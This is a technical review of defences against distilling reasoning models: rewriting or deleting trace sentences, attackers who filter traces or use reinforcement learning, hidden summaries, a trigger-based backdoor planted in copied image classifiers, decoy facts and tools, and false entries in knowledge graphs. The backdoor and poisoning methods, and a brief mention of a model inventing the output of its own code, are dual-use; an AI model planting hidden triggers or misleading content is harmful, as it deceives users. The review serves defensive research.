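The result also depends on which model the attacker trains. When Dao and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of the Llama model, the copy was 78.6% accurate on GSM8K at the weakest setting and 73.9% at the next. Their tests of the adapter's components are hard to interpret. Without the rule for conflicting gradients, the copy was 42.0% accurate at a similar target accuracy, compared with 34.2% for the full method. But the 34.2% comes from a single run, and that setting averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

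### Rewriting a finished trace

Ma and colleagues let the target write its trace normally and then have another language model rewrite it. Their first instruction was simply to make the trace unhelpful for distillation but keep the correct final answer.

They also searched for a better instruction automatically. A language model proposed candidates, and the researchers scored each one by rewriting 100 GSM8K traces with it and training three small stand-ins on the results:

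$$f = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{s}\big[\text{Acc}(s\text{, original traces}) - \text{Acc}(s\text{, rewritten traces})\big]$$

The language model proposed new instructions with access to the scores of earlier ones. After five rounds, the best instruction did not mention distillation. It was to use formal and densely technical language, "obfuscating its clarity for a non-specialist audience".

The target was again the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. The table shows what three copies learned from the original traces, the rewritten traces, and the final answers alone.

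| Copy and task | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

These effects are by far the largest of any text defence. The second copy is the same Llama model that Dao and colleagues trained, which answered 43.5% of GSM8K questions in their tests before any training. An attacker who trained it on rewritten traces would have ruined it.

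The last column shows how text differs from classification, where an attacker can train a copy on labels alone. Final answers are a poor substitute for a reasoning trace, because a copy trained on them learns to answer without working through the problem. An attacker could still use the answers in reinforcement learning, where the copy writes its own reasoning and is rewarded for reaching the right result.

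The target's accuracy also appeared to improve, from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and by about 22% on MATH, because the much larger rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A provider defending its best model has no larger model to do this, so the tests with rewriters no larger than the target are more realistic. When the 7-billion-parameter target rewrote its own traces, its accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.1% and the Llama copy's fell from 57.7% to 30.2%. When the 120-billion-parameter model did so, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.3% and the copy's from 54.5% to 19.9%. Even these results are much better for the provider than those of antidistillation sampling or the adapters.

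Rewriting takes more computation because the provider has to generate every trace twice. The second version can't begin until the first is complete, so users wait longer before they see anything.

It is unclear why the rewriting works so well. When Ma and colleagues told the target to use obscure technical language from the start, the copies stayed within 3% of the accuracy they reached with normal traces. The researchers conclude that the provider has to produce good reasoning first and then degrade it. The rewriter may harm the copy by merging or leaving out steps as well as by using difficult vocabulary, or the target may have ignored the style instruction while it was reasoning.

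The researchers also tried calculating the changes. They treated each token as a list of numbers, moved those numbers in the direction that would most increase a stand-in model's loss, and replaced each token with the one nearest to the result. This changed more than 100 tokens per GSM8K trace on average but protected the target much less than the written instructions did. Swapping 30 individually chosen tokens had little effect.

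### Deleting influential sentences

Hartman and colleagues argue that a defence should be hard to detect, because an attacker who notices it can work around it. Their method, TARS, only removes sentences from a trace. It looks for what earlier researchers called thought anchors, the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. Many of these are plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

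To find them, the provider looks at the target's attention heads, the parts of the model that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some keep returning to a few sentences. The provider picks 32 such heads, using 200 example traces, and gives sentence $j$ a score:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\ \underset{i>j+4}{\text{mean}}\ A_r[i,j]$$

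$R$ is the set of chosen heads, and $A_r[i,j]$ is the average attention from sentence $i$ to sentence $j$ in head $r$. The score counts attention only from sentences more than four places later, so that a sentence doesn't score highly just because the next one refers to it.

The provider also sorts the sentences into types by keyword. It deletes expressions of uncertainty first, then plans, then self-checks, and then other sentences. Within each type, it deletes the highest-scoring sentences first. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer. The deletions can't change the target's accuracy because they happen after it has finished running. The method needs one extra run of the target per trace and no stand-in.

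Before testing the defence, the researchers checked whether a copy learns to rely on the same sentences as the target. On MATH, training the copy on the target's traces raised the correlation between the two models' rankings of sentences from 0.70 to 0.78. The correlation was already fairly high before training, so copying accounts for only a small part of it.

TARS lowered the accuracy of copies on GSM8K, on MATH for two of three copies, and on a harder mathematics set with a 12-billion-parameter target. Deleting random sentences lowered accuracy much less. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, TARS had no effect on any of the three copies. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that TARS fails when traces lack the types of sentence it looks for.

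Another language model rated the traces from 1 to 5. Target accuracy stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K.

| Sentences deleted, at most | Rating on MATH | Rating on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 4.68 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 2.56 | 1.06 |

School problems need only short traces, so deleting 20 sentences leaves almost nothing, even though user accuracy is unchanged. Light deletion can also mislead readers. If the target makes a mistake and later corrects it, TARS may delete the sentence acknowledging the mistake. The reader then sees two conflicting results and cannot tell which to trust.

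The paper also offers a mathematical limit on detectability. Suppose the target chooses each token from the previous $m$ tokens and never gives an allowed token a probability below $\gamma$. If $k$ separate stretches are deleted, the difference between the distributions of altered and normal traces of the same length is at most

$$\text{KL} \le k\,m\log\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The difference therefore grows at most linearly with $k$. But this limit restricts a detector only when it is around 1 or less. With ten deletions, $m = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, the limit is about 6,900, so the formula doesn't rule out a detector that recognises almost every altered trace.

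### Attackers who clean up the traces

An attacker can read the traces before training on them and discard, repair or replace the bad ones. Each of the 2026 papers tests some version of this.

Ma and colleagues paraphrased their rewritten traces with Parrot, a 2021 tool, and trained copies on the result. These copies were even less accurate than copies trained directly on the rewritten traces. The researchers think paraphrasing further damaged the step-by-step structure that a copy needs. They also tried a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps, but this made the copies worse too.

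The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it looks. An attacker today would more likely give each trace to a modern language model and ask for a clear version with every step written out, which would reverse the provider's instruction instead of just rewording the text. Many open models can already solve GSM8K problems and could fill in missing steps. This matters less on problems that only the target can solve, but nobody has measured the defence on those problems. Dao and colleagues did not test paraphrasing.

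In a test of filtering, the attacker measured each trace's perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to a language model, and discarded the most surprising 20%. The table gives the copy's accuracy on GSM8K from single runs.

| Target accuracy | Adapters, all traces | Adapters, filtered | Antidistillation, all traces | Antidistillation, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
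| About 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| About 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering helped the attacker more against the adapters than against antidistillation sampling, and at the two strongest settings it reversed the adapters' advantage. It raised the last copy's score by 10 points, from 34.2% to above the 43.5% it had before training, although some of that recovery may be chance because 34.2% was unusually low.

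Perplexity is a poor way to spot antidistillation sampling because the repeated words in its traces are easy to predict. Ma and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2.31 for these traces and 2.33 for normal ones. DOGe's traces scored 1.42, so an attacker looking for them would need to discard the most predictable text. The rewritten traces scored 3.79, and an attacker could probably also identify them by their style. This would gain the attacker little if every trace from the target had been rewritten.

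Hartman and colleagues tested repeated queries on MATH. Their attacker sent each problem four times, discarded wrong answers and trained a copy on the longest remaining trace, on the theory that TARS had damaged it least. The copy's accuracy was almost unchanged at 11.9% against TARS with ten deletions, but rose from 7.9% to 11.0% against antidistillation sampling.

In a second test, the attacker countered antidistillation sampling by keeping the shortest correct trace and removing repeated tokens, which raised the copy's accuracy to 10.5%. The equivalent attack on TARS lowered it to 9.0%. The researchers conclude that TARS is robust and antidistillation sampling is fragile, but even after the best attack, the copy learned slightly less from antidistillation sampling than from TARS. Antidistillation sampling also harmed users far more, cutting the target's accuracy on the training problems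 from 56.0% to about 36%.

An attacker can't recover sentences that TARS deletes every time by asking again. The attacker could ask a language model to supply the missing plans and checks, but Hartman and colleagues did not try this. They also trained each copy only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. The attacker had to know the correct answers in advance to discard the wrong ones, which is easy with a public problem set and harder with new questions.

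Hartman and colleagues also mention a different approach, proposed by Diao and colleagues in 2026, that makes the random choices behind answers to similar prompts match across an attacker's accounts. Each answer looks normal on its own, but the training data the attacker collects across many accounts should be less varied. This defence could spare individual users the faults described above.

### Nobody has asked the readers

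None of these studies reports asking ordinary users to read the altered traces. Savani and colleagues measured accuracy and printed examples. Ma, Dao and Hartman, each with colleagues, used language models as judges. The only systematic check by people was by Dao and colleagues, who read 100 traces themselves to test whether the reasoning was valid, but not whether a customer could use it.

A language model may be a poor judge of how readable a text is to non-specialists, the readers who matter most. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a language model acting as judge gave the rewritten traces 3.73 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.96 for the originals. But the rewriter was told to make the text unclear to non-specialists, and the judge had been trained on vast amounts of technical writing. A student who asked for help with a wallet problem would probably give the rewritten traces a lower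 score.

Scores for the same method also vary between judges. At $\lambda = 0.08$ on MATH, Hartman and colleagues' judge rated antidistillation sampling 4.44 out of 5, slightly below the 4.62 it gave without the defense. Ma and colleagues' judge rated the method 2.71 at $\lambda = 0.0868$, also on MATH. The two groups also used different questions and may have scaled $\lambda$ differently.

A provider could learn more by putting deliberate errors in both normal and altered traces, then recording how many errors people find and how long it takes. This would measure how well users can check the answer, which is the main reason for showing a trace.

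## Whether the damage lasts when the attacker trains further

Most tests of text defences measure the copy as soon as it has trained on the target's answers, but an attacker can keep training it after that. Antidistillation sampling steers the target towards words that are bad to learn from. Savani and colleagues reported in a talk that it cut a copy's accuracy from 62% to about 45% while the target stayed 80% accurate.

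The attacker's obvious next step is reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The model writes many answers to each question, a program checks which are right, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a defence that looks effective before this step can be useless after it.

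### Why an attacker would use both methods

Javaheri and colleagues trained small open models on the same mathematics questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K (the school problems) and two sets of competition problems, MATH500 and Minerva Math. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

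| Model | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation on seven of the eight models compared. The exception was a mathematics model that tended to write Python code and then make up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this behavior, while distillation removed it.

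The two methods work well together because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that the model happens to write. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.001$, the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts is less than 1%, so training has almost nothing to reward. If distillation raises $p$ to 0.05, that chance rises to 34%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation raised the chance of success over many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy more.

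They also give a theoretical reason. On average, distillation minimises

$$D(p_t\,\|\,p_s) = \sum_x p_t(x)\log\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $p_t(x)$ and $p_s(x)$ are the probabilities that the target and the copy give to an answer $x$. Reinforcement learning behaves more like minimising $D(p_s\,\|\,p_t)$, with a perfect target. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the target gives each a probability of 0.5. One copy gives them 0.4 each and a wrong answer 0.2, while another copy always writes the first solution. The distillation loss is 0.22 for the first copy and infinite for the second, which never writes the second solution. With the roles reversed, the loss is infinite for the first copy, which sometimes writes an answer the target never would, and 0.69 for the second. Distillation therefore favours a copy that knows both solutions but makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning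 favours one that is reliable with a single method.

### Antidistillation sampling before and after

To test the defence, Javaheri and colleagues used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters as the target and one with 0.5 billion as the copy. They chose three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the target's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. For example, a target that normally got 70% of questions right would get 63%, 49% and about 10% right.

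| Traces the copy trained on | Copy accuracy before reinforcement learning | Copy accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Low strength (target loses 10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Medium strength (target loses 30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| High strength (target loses 86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, the low and medium strengths of the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by 3.1 and 7.3 points. After reinforcement learning, the copies trained on altered traces were both slightly more accurate than the one trained on unaltered traces. The difference is probably chance, since the undefended copy finished at 40.6% in this experiment and 41.6% in a nearly identical one.

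The damage lasted only at the highest strength, where the target had become a very bad teacher. In one printed example from a similar setting, the target had to find the price of a soda from the cost of two mixed orders of burgers and sodas. It assumed prices at the start, broke off to write instructions for a mathematics teacher, and answered 45 cents instead of 90. Even at the highest strength, the copy recovered almost completely on the school problems, scoring 45.3% compared with 45.6% for the undefended copy. It still did worse on the competition problems, such as MATH500, where it scored 26.2% instead of 36.8%.

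These results are harder to interpret because the unaltered traces gave the attacker almost no benefit for the defence to remove. In the first row of the table, a model that never saw the target's answers reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning alone, so the traces had added only 0.3 points. Javaheri and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that their Qwen copies performed equally well after reinforcement learning whether or not they had first learned from another model.

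The result was different when the copy was Llama-3.2-3B and the target was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the copy was 27.9% accurate if it had trained on unaltered traces, 22.3% with the defence at low strength and 21.4% at medium strength. Reinforcement learning alone gave 24.3%, although that figure seems to come from training on easier questions. In this test, training on the target's unaltered answers raised the copy's accuracy by several points, and the defence removed the whole gain.

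Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the Llama copy may have suffered simply because the model it learned from was worse. A provider could test this by training another copy on an undefended model that makes as many mistakes as the defended one. If the two copies did equally well, the defence would be no better than selling a worse model.

An attacker whose copy turns out badly can also discard it and start again from the original model. The attacker then loses at most the cost of the queries and training, plus whatever advantage good traces would have given over reinforcement learning alone.

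### Whether a 10% loss rules out the defence

Javaheri and colleagues think that even the low strength would degrade users' results too much for a provider to deploy it, because providers compete and customers would rather have a better model with weaker protection. Weaker settings didn't help in their tests. The Llama copy's accuracy before reinforcement learning was 18.4% and 18.7% at the two they tried, compared with 18.5% without the defence.

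This argument is convincing if the provider alters every customer's answers, but less so if it alters only those sent to suspicious accounts. It also depends on how much the particular defence reduces the target model's accuracy. When Ma and colleagues' target rewrote its own traces, its accuracy fell by less than one point, while the copy's fell by more than 27 points. Javaheri and colleagues did not test whether reinforcement learning would undo that damage to the copy too.

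### Summaries protect less than they seem to

Many providers return a summary instead of the reasoning trace. The summary is lossy, meaning it leaves out information and many different traces could have produced it. The provider writes it after the model has finished reasoning, so it doesn't change the accuracy of the final answer.

Users can't follow every step when a model's reasoning is hidden. In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) argues that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise models that work on long tasks on their own. The reasoning is often the first sign that such a task is going wrong, so hiding it can delay someone from stopping the model. The accuracy figures in these studies would not measure this loss.

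An attacker who trains on less detailed text loses some accuracy at first. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) studied shortened traces as a way to make legitimate distillation cheaper. They cut traces from two large models to between 9% and 21% of their original length. Training on the shortened traces was 2 to 7.6 times as fast, but the copies trained on full traces were the most accurate.

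Javaheri and colleagues found that much of this loss disappears after reinforcement learning. They trained two Llama-3.2-3B models to copy a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One copy trained on the full traces and the other on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the copies averaged 21.5% and 21.8% on the two sets of competition problems, compared with about 16% for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

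A summary still contains the method for solving the problem. For the burger question, that might be to write one equation for each order and solve them together. The summary leaves out the arithmetic, but a much weaker model can do that. The reconstructed reasoning only has to help the copy solve some problems it couldn't solve before, even if it differs from what the target wrote. Reinforcement learning can then make the copy more reliable.

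Two further tests support this explanation. Training on solutions that the weaker model wrote without seeing the summaries gave the copy no lasting advantage, so the benefit came from the information in the summaries. Training directly on the summaries also gave no lasting advantage. Summaries therefore do stop an attacker who uses them unchanged.

Summaries kept some of their effect even against the stronger attacker. On the school problems, the copy trained on reconstructed reasoning scored 36.7%, compared with 48.7% for full traces and 40.7% for reinforcement learning alone. After a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, the loss on the school problems disappeared, but a gap of about two points appeared on the competition problems. Javaheri and colleagues concentrate on the competition problems because attackers are more likely to want help with hard questions.

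The researchers also tested three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained hidden traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini through a weakness that they reported to the companies, but had none from Gemini for comparison. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on the hidden traces averaged 29.1% for Claude and 28.8% for GPT-5 mini, and copies that relied on the summaries did similarly well. Reformatting the full traces changed their scores by 2 to 3 points, so this experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit from hiding them.

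Summaries can still be useful for other reasons. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries reportedly prevent customers from seeing passwords and access keys that appear in the hidden reasoning, and that they make more work for an attacker.

### OpenAI's comparison

An internal study that OpenAI published in November 2026 addressed the same question in a different field. The company wanted to know whether training on a model's harmless work in programming and defensive security could also teach a copy skills useful for cyberattacks. The study compared a copy trained on exact traces with one trained on what customers normally see.

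The copy trained on exact traces usually did better at first. OpenAI then gave both copies what O’Shei describes as lightweight reinforcement learning and tested them with different inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model may use to answer a question.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at higher budgets, but OKDiario reports that advantage only at the largest budget tested and says the other copy was ahead at smaller ones. OKDiario also reports OpenAI's conclusion that hiding the reasoning may limit how much cyberattack capability a copy acquires.

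Both studies found that exact traces gave a clear advantage before reinforcement learning and a less consistent one afterwards, but they differ on whether hiding the traces still helps. OpenAI bases its conclusion on results at the largest reasoning budget, which matters if attackers can let a copy reason for a long time about a valuable target. Javaheri and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens in their tests. They found that a longer limit during reinforcement learning made no difference, but their small copies rarely needed one, so their experiments are weak evidence about a model that can use a much larger budget.

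Griot and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason the other copy did better at small budgets. Their copies trained on shortened traces wrote answers 3 to 19 times shorter than copies trained on full traces did. A copy that has learned to reason at length may run out of computation before it reaches an answer, while one trained on summaries finishes in time. OpenAI's copies may have behaved the same way.

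The attackers in the two studies may also have differed. If OpenAI trained its copy on the summaries unchanged, an attacker who first filled in the missing steps might get a better copy than OpenAI did.

### Larger models and other tasks

Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on copies with up to 3 billion parameters, because they couldn't afford more. A company trying to compete with the leading models would train a far larger one. They note that summaries reveal information whatever the copy's size, but say nobody has yet shown whether larger models benefit from it in the same way. Size could matter in either direction, since a large copy might fill in missing steps more easily, or it might learn subtle methods from full traces that a small copy can't use.

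The tests were all on mathematics, where a program can check every answer. Programming is similar, since an attacker can run the code. Legal advice, literary translations and doctors' explanations to patients are much harder to check automatically. If a defence made a copy worse at these tasks, reinforcement learning on checkable problems might not repair the damage.

The evidence on altered text also comes from a single method, antidistillation sampling. Javaheri and colleagues expect other methods that disguise the text without removing its meaning to fail as well, because rephrasing tends to destroy subtle patterns. This is plausible for methods that rely on odd word choices, but less certain for a method like TARS, which deletes whole sentences of reasoning. Still, Javaheri and colleagues' results with summaries suggest that an attacker could replace many of the deleted sentences.

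### Which attacker a test should assume

According to Javaheri and colleagues, every earlier study they knew of, including one by Anthropic, measured the copied model without giving it any reinforcement learning. *DistillGuard (2026)*, which compares several defences for language models, tests them only against a naive attacker who trains on the answers as received. It argues that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against better ones. This is right if the better attacker can always fall back on the simple method. But a defence that passes this test may still fail against a better attacker.

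Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, want researchers to judge each defence by the attacker's best response to it, which might include discarding some answers or giving more weight to others. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that someone could realistically carry out, the figure that matters for a defence $D$ is

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\ \text{copy accuracy}(A, D)$$

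Adding another attack to the set can only raise this figure or leave it unchanged. The argument over reinforcement learning is about whether the set should include it.

A rival AI company clearly has the means to train further with reinforcement learning, since such companies already use it to train their own models. A small firm or a lone programmer may not have the money, because reinforcement learning usually takes more computation than any other stage of training after pretraining. Javaheri and colleagues used four powerful graphics processors at a time even for their small copies. A provider worried mainly about small imitators could still learn something from tests that stop after distillation.

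In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) recommend basing the attacker's budget on what real attackers can do and reporting results for several kinds of attacker. One defence in their experiments removed most of the benefit of copying under one set of assumptions but failed under another, where the attacker needed to add only a single token. They also advise providers to retest whenever they change what customers can send or receive.

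### Defences that look across many answers

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that changing individual answers can ever stop a determined copier, because honest customers may send the same requests. For example, leaving steps out of a proof makes more work for the honest customer as well as the copier.

They make an exception for defences limited to one dangerous subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity requests, which reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to copy its skills in that field. Security professionals with legitimate reasons also lose some help, but customers who ask about other subjects are unaffected.

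For other subjects, the researchers recommend batch-level defences, which look for an attack across a set of related queries instead of judging each one separately. Besides distillation, they might catch attackers who ask the target model to grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning, and attackers who send many variations of a prompt to find one that gets past a model's safeguards. A defence that only disguises the reasoning trace wouldn't stop either kind of attack.

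Javaheri and colleagues did not build or test a batch-level defence. They believe providers' existing systems mostly identify campaigns after the attacker has collected the data. To intervene in time, a provider would have to connect related queries as they arrived, even when attackers spread them over many accounts in different places. OpenAI already looks for coordinated campaigns and, according to OKDiario, acts against the whole network of accounts once it confirms a violation.

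Grouping accounts creates a new kind of false positive. Three hundred students with the same homework might ask similar questions from different accounts on the same evening, and each might request every step of the solution. A provider that treated them as one campaign would cut off or mislead all 300, though none had done anything unusual.

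## Planting decoys and false records

A provider can plant decoys and false records in a model's answers, in the material the model reads before answering, or in its training data. Where the provider plants them largely determines which honest users might encounter them.

### In the answers: a hidden trigger

In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a way to plant a backdoor in copies of an image classifier. When a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the copy gives a label that the provider chose in advance. For example, a copied mole classifier might call every mole "harmless" if the picture has a small patch of odd pixels near the corner.

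People who plant backdoors usually add a trigger to some of the training pictures. A provider can't do this, because the attacker uses its own pictures and takes only the answers from the provider. Wang, Gu and colleagues instead exploit a weakness that image classifiers already have. A single pattern of pixel changes, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can push many different pictures towards the same label. They alter the answers so that copies trained on them develop this weakness to a pattern the provider knows.

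The provider keeps most of its model and replaces only the last layer, which turns a picture's features into scores for the labels:

$$H(x) = W\,F_{\text{feat}}(x) + b$$

It adjusts this layer in 30 rounds. In each round, the provider trains a small stand-in for the copy on the new layer's answers, using pictures from a collection of 5,000. Next, it searches for the patch $\delta$ that most reliably makes the stand-in choose the label $y_{\text{target}}$. Finally, it changes $W$ and $b$ to reduce

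$$\mathcal{L}\big(H(x),F(x)\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(H(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $F$ is the original model. The first term keeps answers to ordinary pictures close to the original ones, and the second trains the layer to give the chosen label whenever the patch is present.

The table shows what happened when a Knockoff Nets attacker sent *HoneypotNet* 30,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Target | Copy accuracy without defence | Copy accuracy with defence | Pictures on which the trigger worked |
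|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| Birds | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
| Everyday objects | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

The copies lost little accuracy, so an attacker who checked only accuracy would probably notice nothing. On the last three datasets, the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of pictures when the copy came from an undefended model.

The trigger also survived an attack that used only labels, and it worked on 79% to 92% of pictures. Most defences that alter scores fail against such attacks. On CIFAR10, the researchers tried one method for detecting backdoors and one for removing them, and neither helped the attacker much.

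Wang, Gu and colleagues assume that a provider can't tell an attacker's queries from anyone else's, so every customer gets the new layer's answers. Their main results include the copies' accuracy but not the accuracy that customers get.

Customers also face a risk that accuracy doesn't measure. The provider has trained the new layer, which answers their queries, to respond to the trigger, so anyone who found the patch could use it to fool the provider's service. An attacker might find it by searching the copy for such a pattern, much as the provider searched the stand-in. The researchers say that the backdoor poses no extra danger to the provider's model because it exists only in the new layer, but that doesn't protect the service customers use.

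The trigger is useful mainly as evidence. If a suspect model gives the chosen label to more than about 10% of pictures that contain the patch but belong to other categories, the provider has good reason to think the model is a copy. Wang, Gu and colleagues also suggest using the trigger to sabotage the copy until its owner abandons it. The provider would need some way to send pictures to the copy, and the sabotage could hurt people who don't know they are using one. For example, a clinic that had unknowingly bought a copy of the mole classifier could miss a melanoma.

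### In the answers: true but useless facts

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste a distiller's queries. Their defence, Knowledge Trap, targets attackers who base each question on the last answer. If a medical model's answer mentions an enzyme, such an attacker extracts the name and asks about the enzyme next, giving priority to subjects its copy covers least. The provider can therefore steer the attacker by mentioning subjects that yield nothing useful.

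The provider first prepares 1,500 facts for each field that are true but of little use, such as obsolete theories, minor classification systems and rare procedures. For medicine, Dai and Dong used a language model to generate 4,230 candidate subjects and removed those that shared many terms with the test questions. They then trained a small model on each remaining subject and kept only those that raised its test score by no more than 0.02. They linked every fact to three others, so each answer gives the attacker three more useless subjects to ask about.

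When an account looks suspicious, the provider answers its question normally and adds a sentence that mentions one of these subjects. An attacker who asks about that subject gets a prepared answer from the collection, which leads to more prepared answers.

After 500 queries, the copy answered 50.1% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 58.3% without the defence. The defence also lowered accuracy from 46.2% to 41.0% on financial questions and from 52.4% to 46.1% on legal ones. Its effect on how often the medical copy agreed with the target depended on how the attacker chose questions.

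| How the attacker chooses questions | Fall in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Follows up names in the last answer | 7.8 |
| Picks the questions its copy is least sure of from a fixed collection | 4.4 |
| Uses a list written in advance | 2.7 |
| Writes questions about its copy's weak points | 2.6 |
| Imitates ordinary questions | 0.9 |

The last figure is smaller than the variation between runs, so an attacker who writes ordinary exam questions avoids the trap almost completely. More queries also help the attacker, because the 1,500 facts eventually run out. The gap in agreement between defended and undefended copies fell from 11.3 points at 1,000 queries to 8.1 points at 2,000.

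Dai and Dong report no harm to honest users, but their evidence for this is weak. The detector gives query number $t$ in a session the score

$$s_t = 0.20 + 0.15\,[\text{long}] + 0.15\,[\text{keyword}] + \min\!\left(0.35,\ 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{500}\right)$$

where each bracket is 1 if the query is long or contains a word such as "explain" or "which", and 0 otherwise. The provider starts adding misleading sentences when the score passes 0.6.

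The researchers ran 8,242 benchmark questions through the detector to estimate false flags and found none. But if each question counts as the start of a session, its score can't exceed about 0.50, so this test could not have produced a false flag. They also simulated honest sessions of 50 queries, where the highest possible score is 0.57. A student who asked 100 long questions beginning with "which" would pass 0.6 after about 70 of them.

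The same formula is hard to reconcile with the reported results for attackers. Its maximum is 0.85, yet Dai and Dong give an average attacker score of 0.86. They also say that the detector recognised the attacker at the fifth query, when the formula gives at most about 0.51. The experiments may have used different settings from the published ones, so a provider would have to repeat the experiments before relying on the detection figures.

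Attackers can also start new sessions. Splitting 500 queries over 20 sessions reduced the drop in agreement to 1.1 points, which is again within the variation between runs.

A wrongly flagged customer still gets the normal answer, which is much better than the random labels or reversed scores that some classifier defences return to suspicious accounts. But the extra sentence can be false even if the fact it introduces is true. One of the templates is "this mechanism shares similarities with", followed by the useless subject, which the provider doesn't choose for its relevance. A medical student who asked how aspirin prevents clots might read that the process resembles an obsolete theory of bodily humours.

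Dai and Dong also compared their defence with HoneypotNet, which lowered agreement by an average of only 1.6 points and users' accuracy by about 1.5%. These results are weak evidence about HoneypotNet as published. The tests targeted GPT-4.1, whose last layer outside researchers can't replace, so Dai and Dong must have tested some adaptation.

### In the context sent to the model

A language model needs a description of each tool it can use, such as a program for reading files. The software puts these descriptions in the model's context, the text the model reads before answering. Source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked in spring 2026 and contained an option called "fake_tools".

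The option's name suggests that Anthropic's servers would add descriptions of tools that don't exist. Anyone who trained a copy on recorded sessions might then teach it to call those tools, and the calls would fail. This is an inference, because code that runs on a customer's computer shows only what the program can request, not what the servers do in response. The code also doesn't show which accounts would receive false tools or how often. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the option's effect on copies or on customers.

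An attacker could probably remove such decoys by checking which tools the program can run. For honest users, the false descriptions would take up space in the context, and the model might occasionally try to use one of the decoy tools.

### In the database behind the model

Many companies connect a language model to a private database so the model can look up facts before answering. Some store the facts as a knowledge graph, in which each entry links two things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Making Theft Useless*, consider a thief who has stolen the whole graph and uses it privately. The owner never sees the thief's answers, so it can't check them for its data.

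The AURA defence mixes false entries into the graph before anyone steals it. Only someone with a secret key can tell the false entries from the real ones.

Suppose the graph contains the entry "drug A treats asthma", and the owner adds "drug A treats gout" and "drug A treats migraine". Every entry carries an encrypted tag. When a researcher at the company asks what drug A treats, the system retrieves all three entries, uses the key to read the tags, and discards the two false ones. The language model receives only the asthma entry and answers correctly. The thief's system retrieves the same three entries but can't read the tags. If its language model picks one at random, it will be wrong two times out of three, and if it lists all three, two of its answers will be false.

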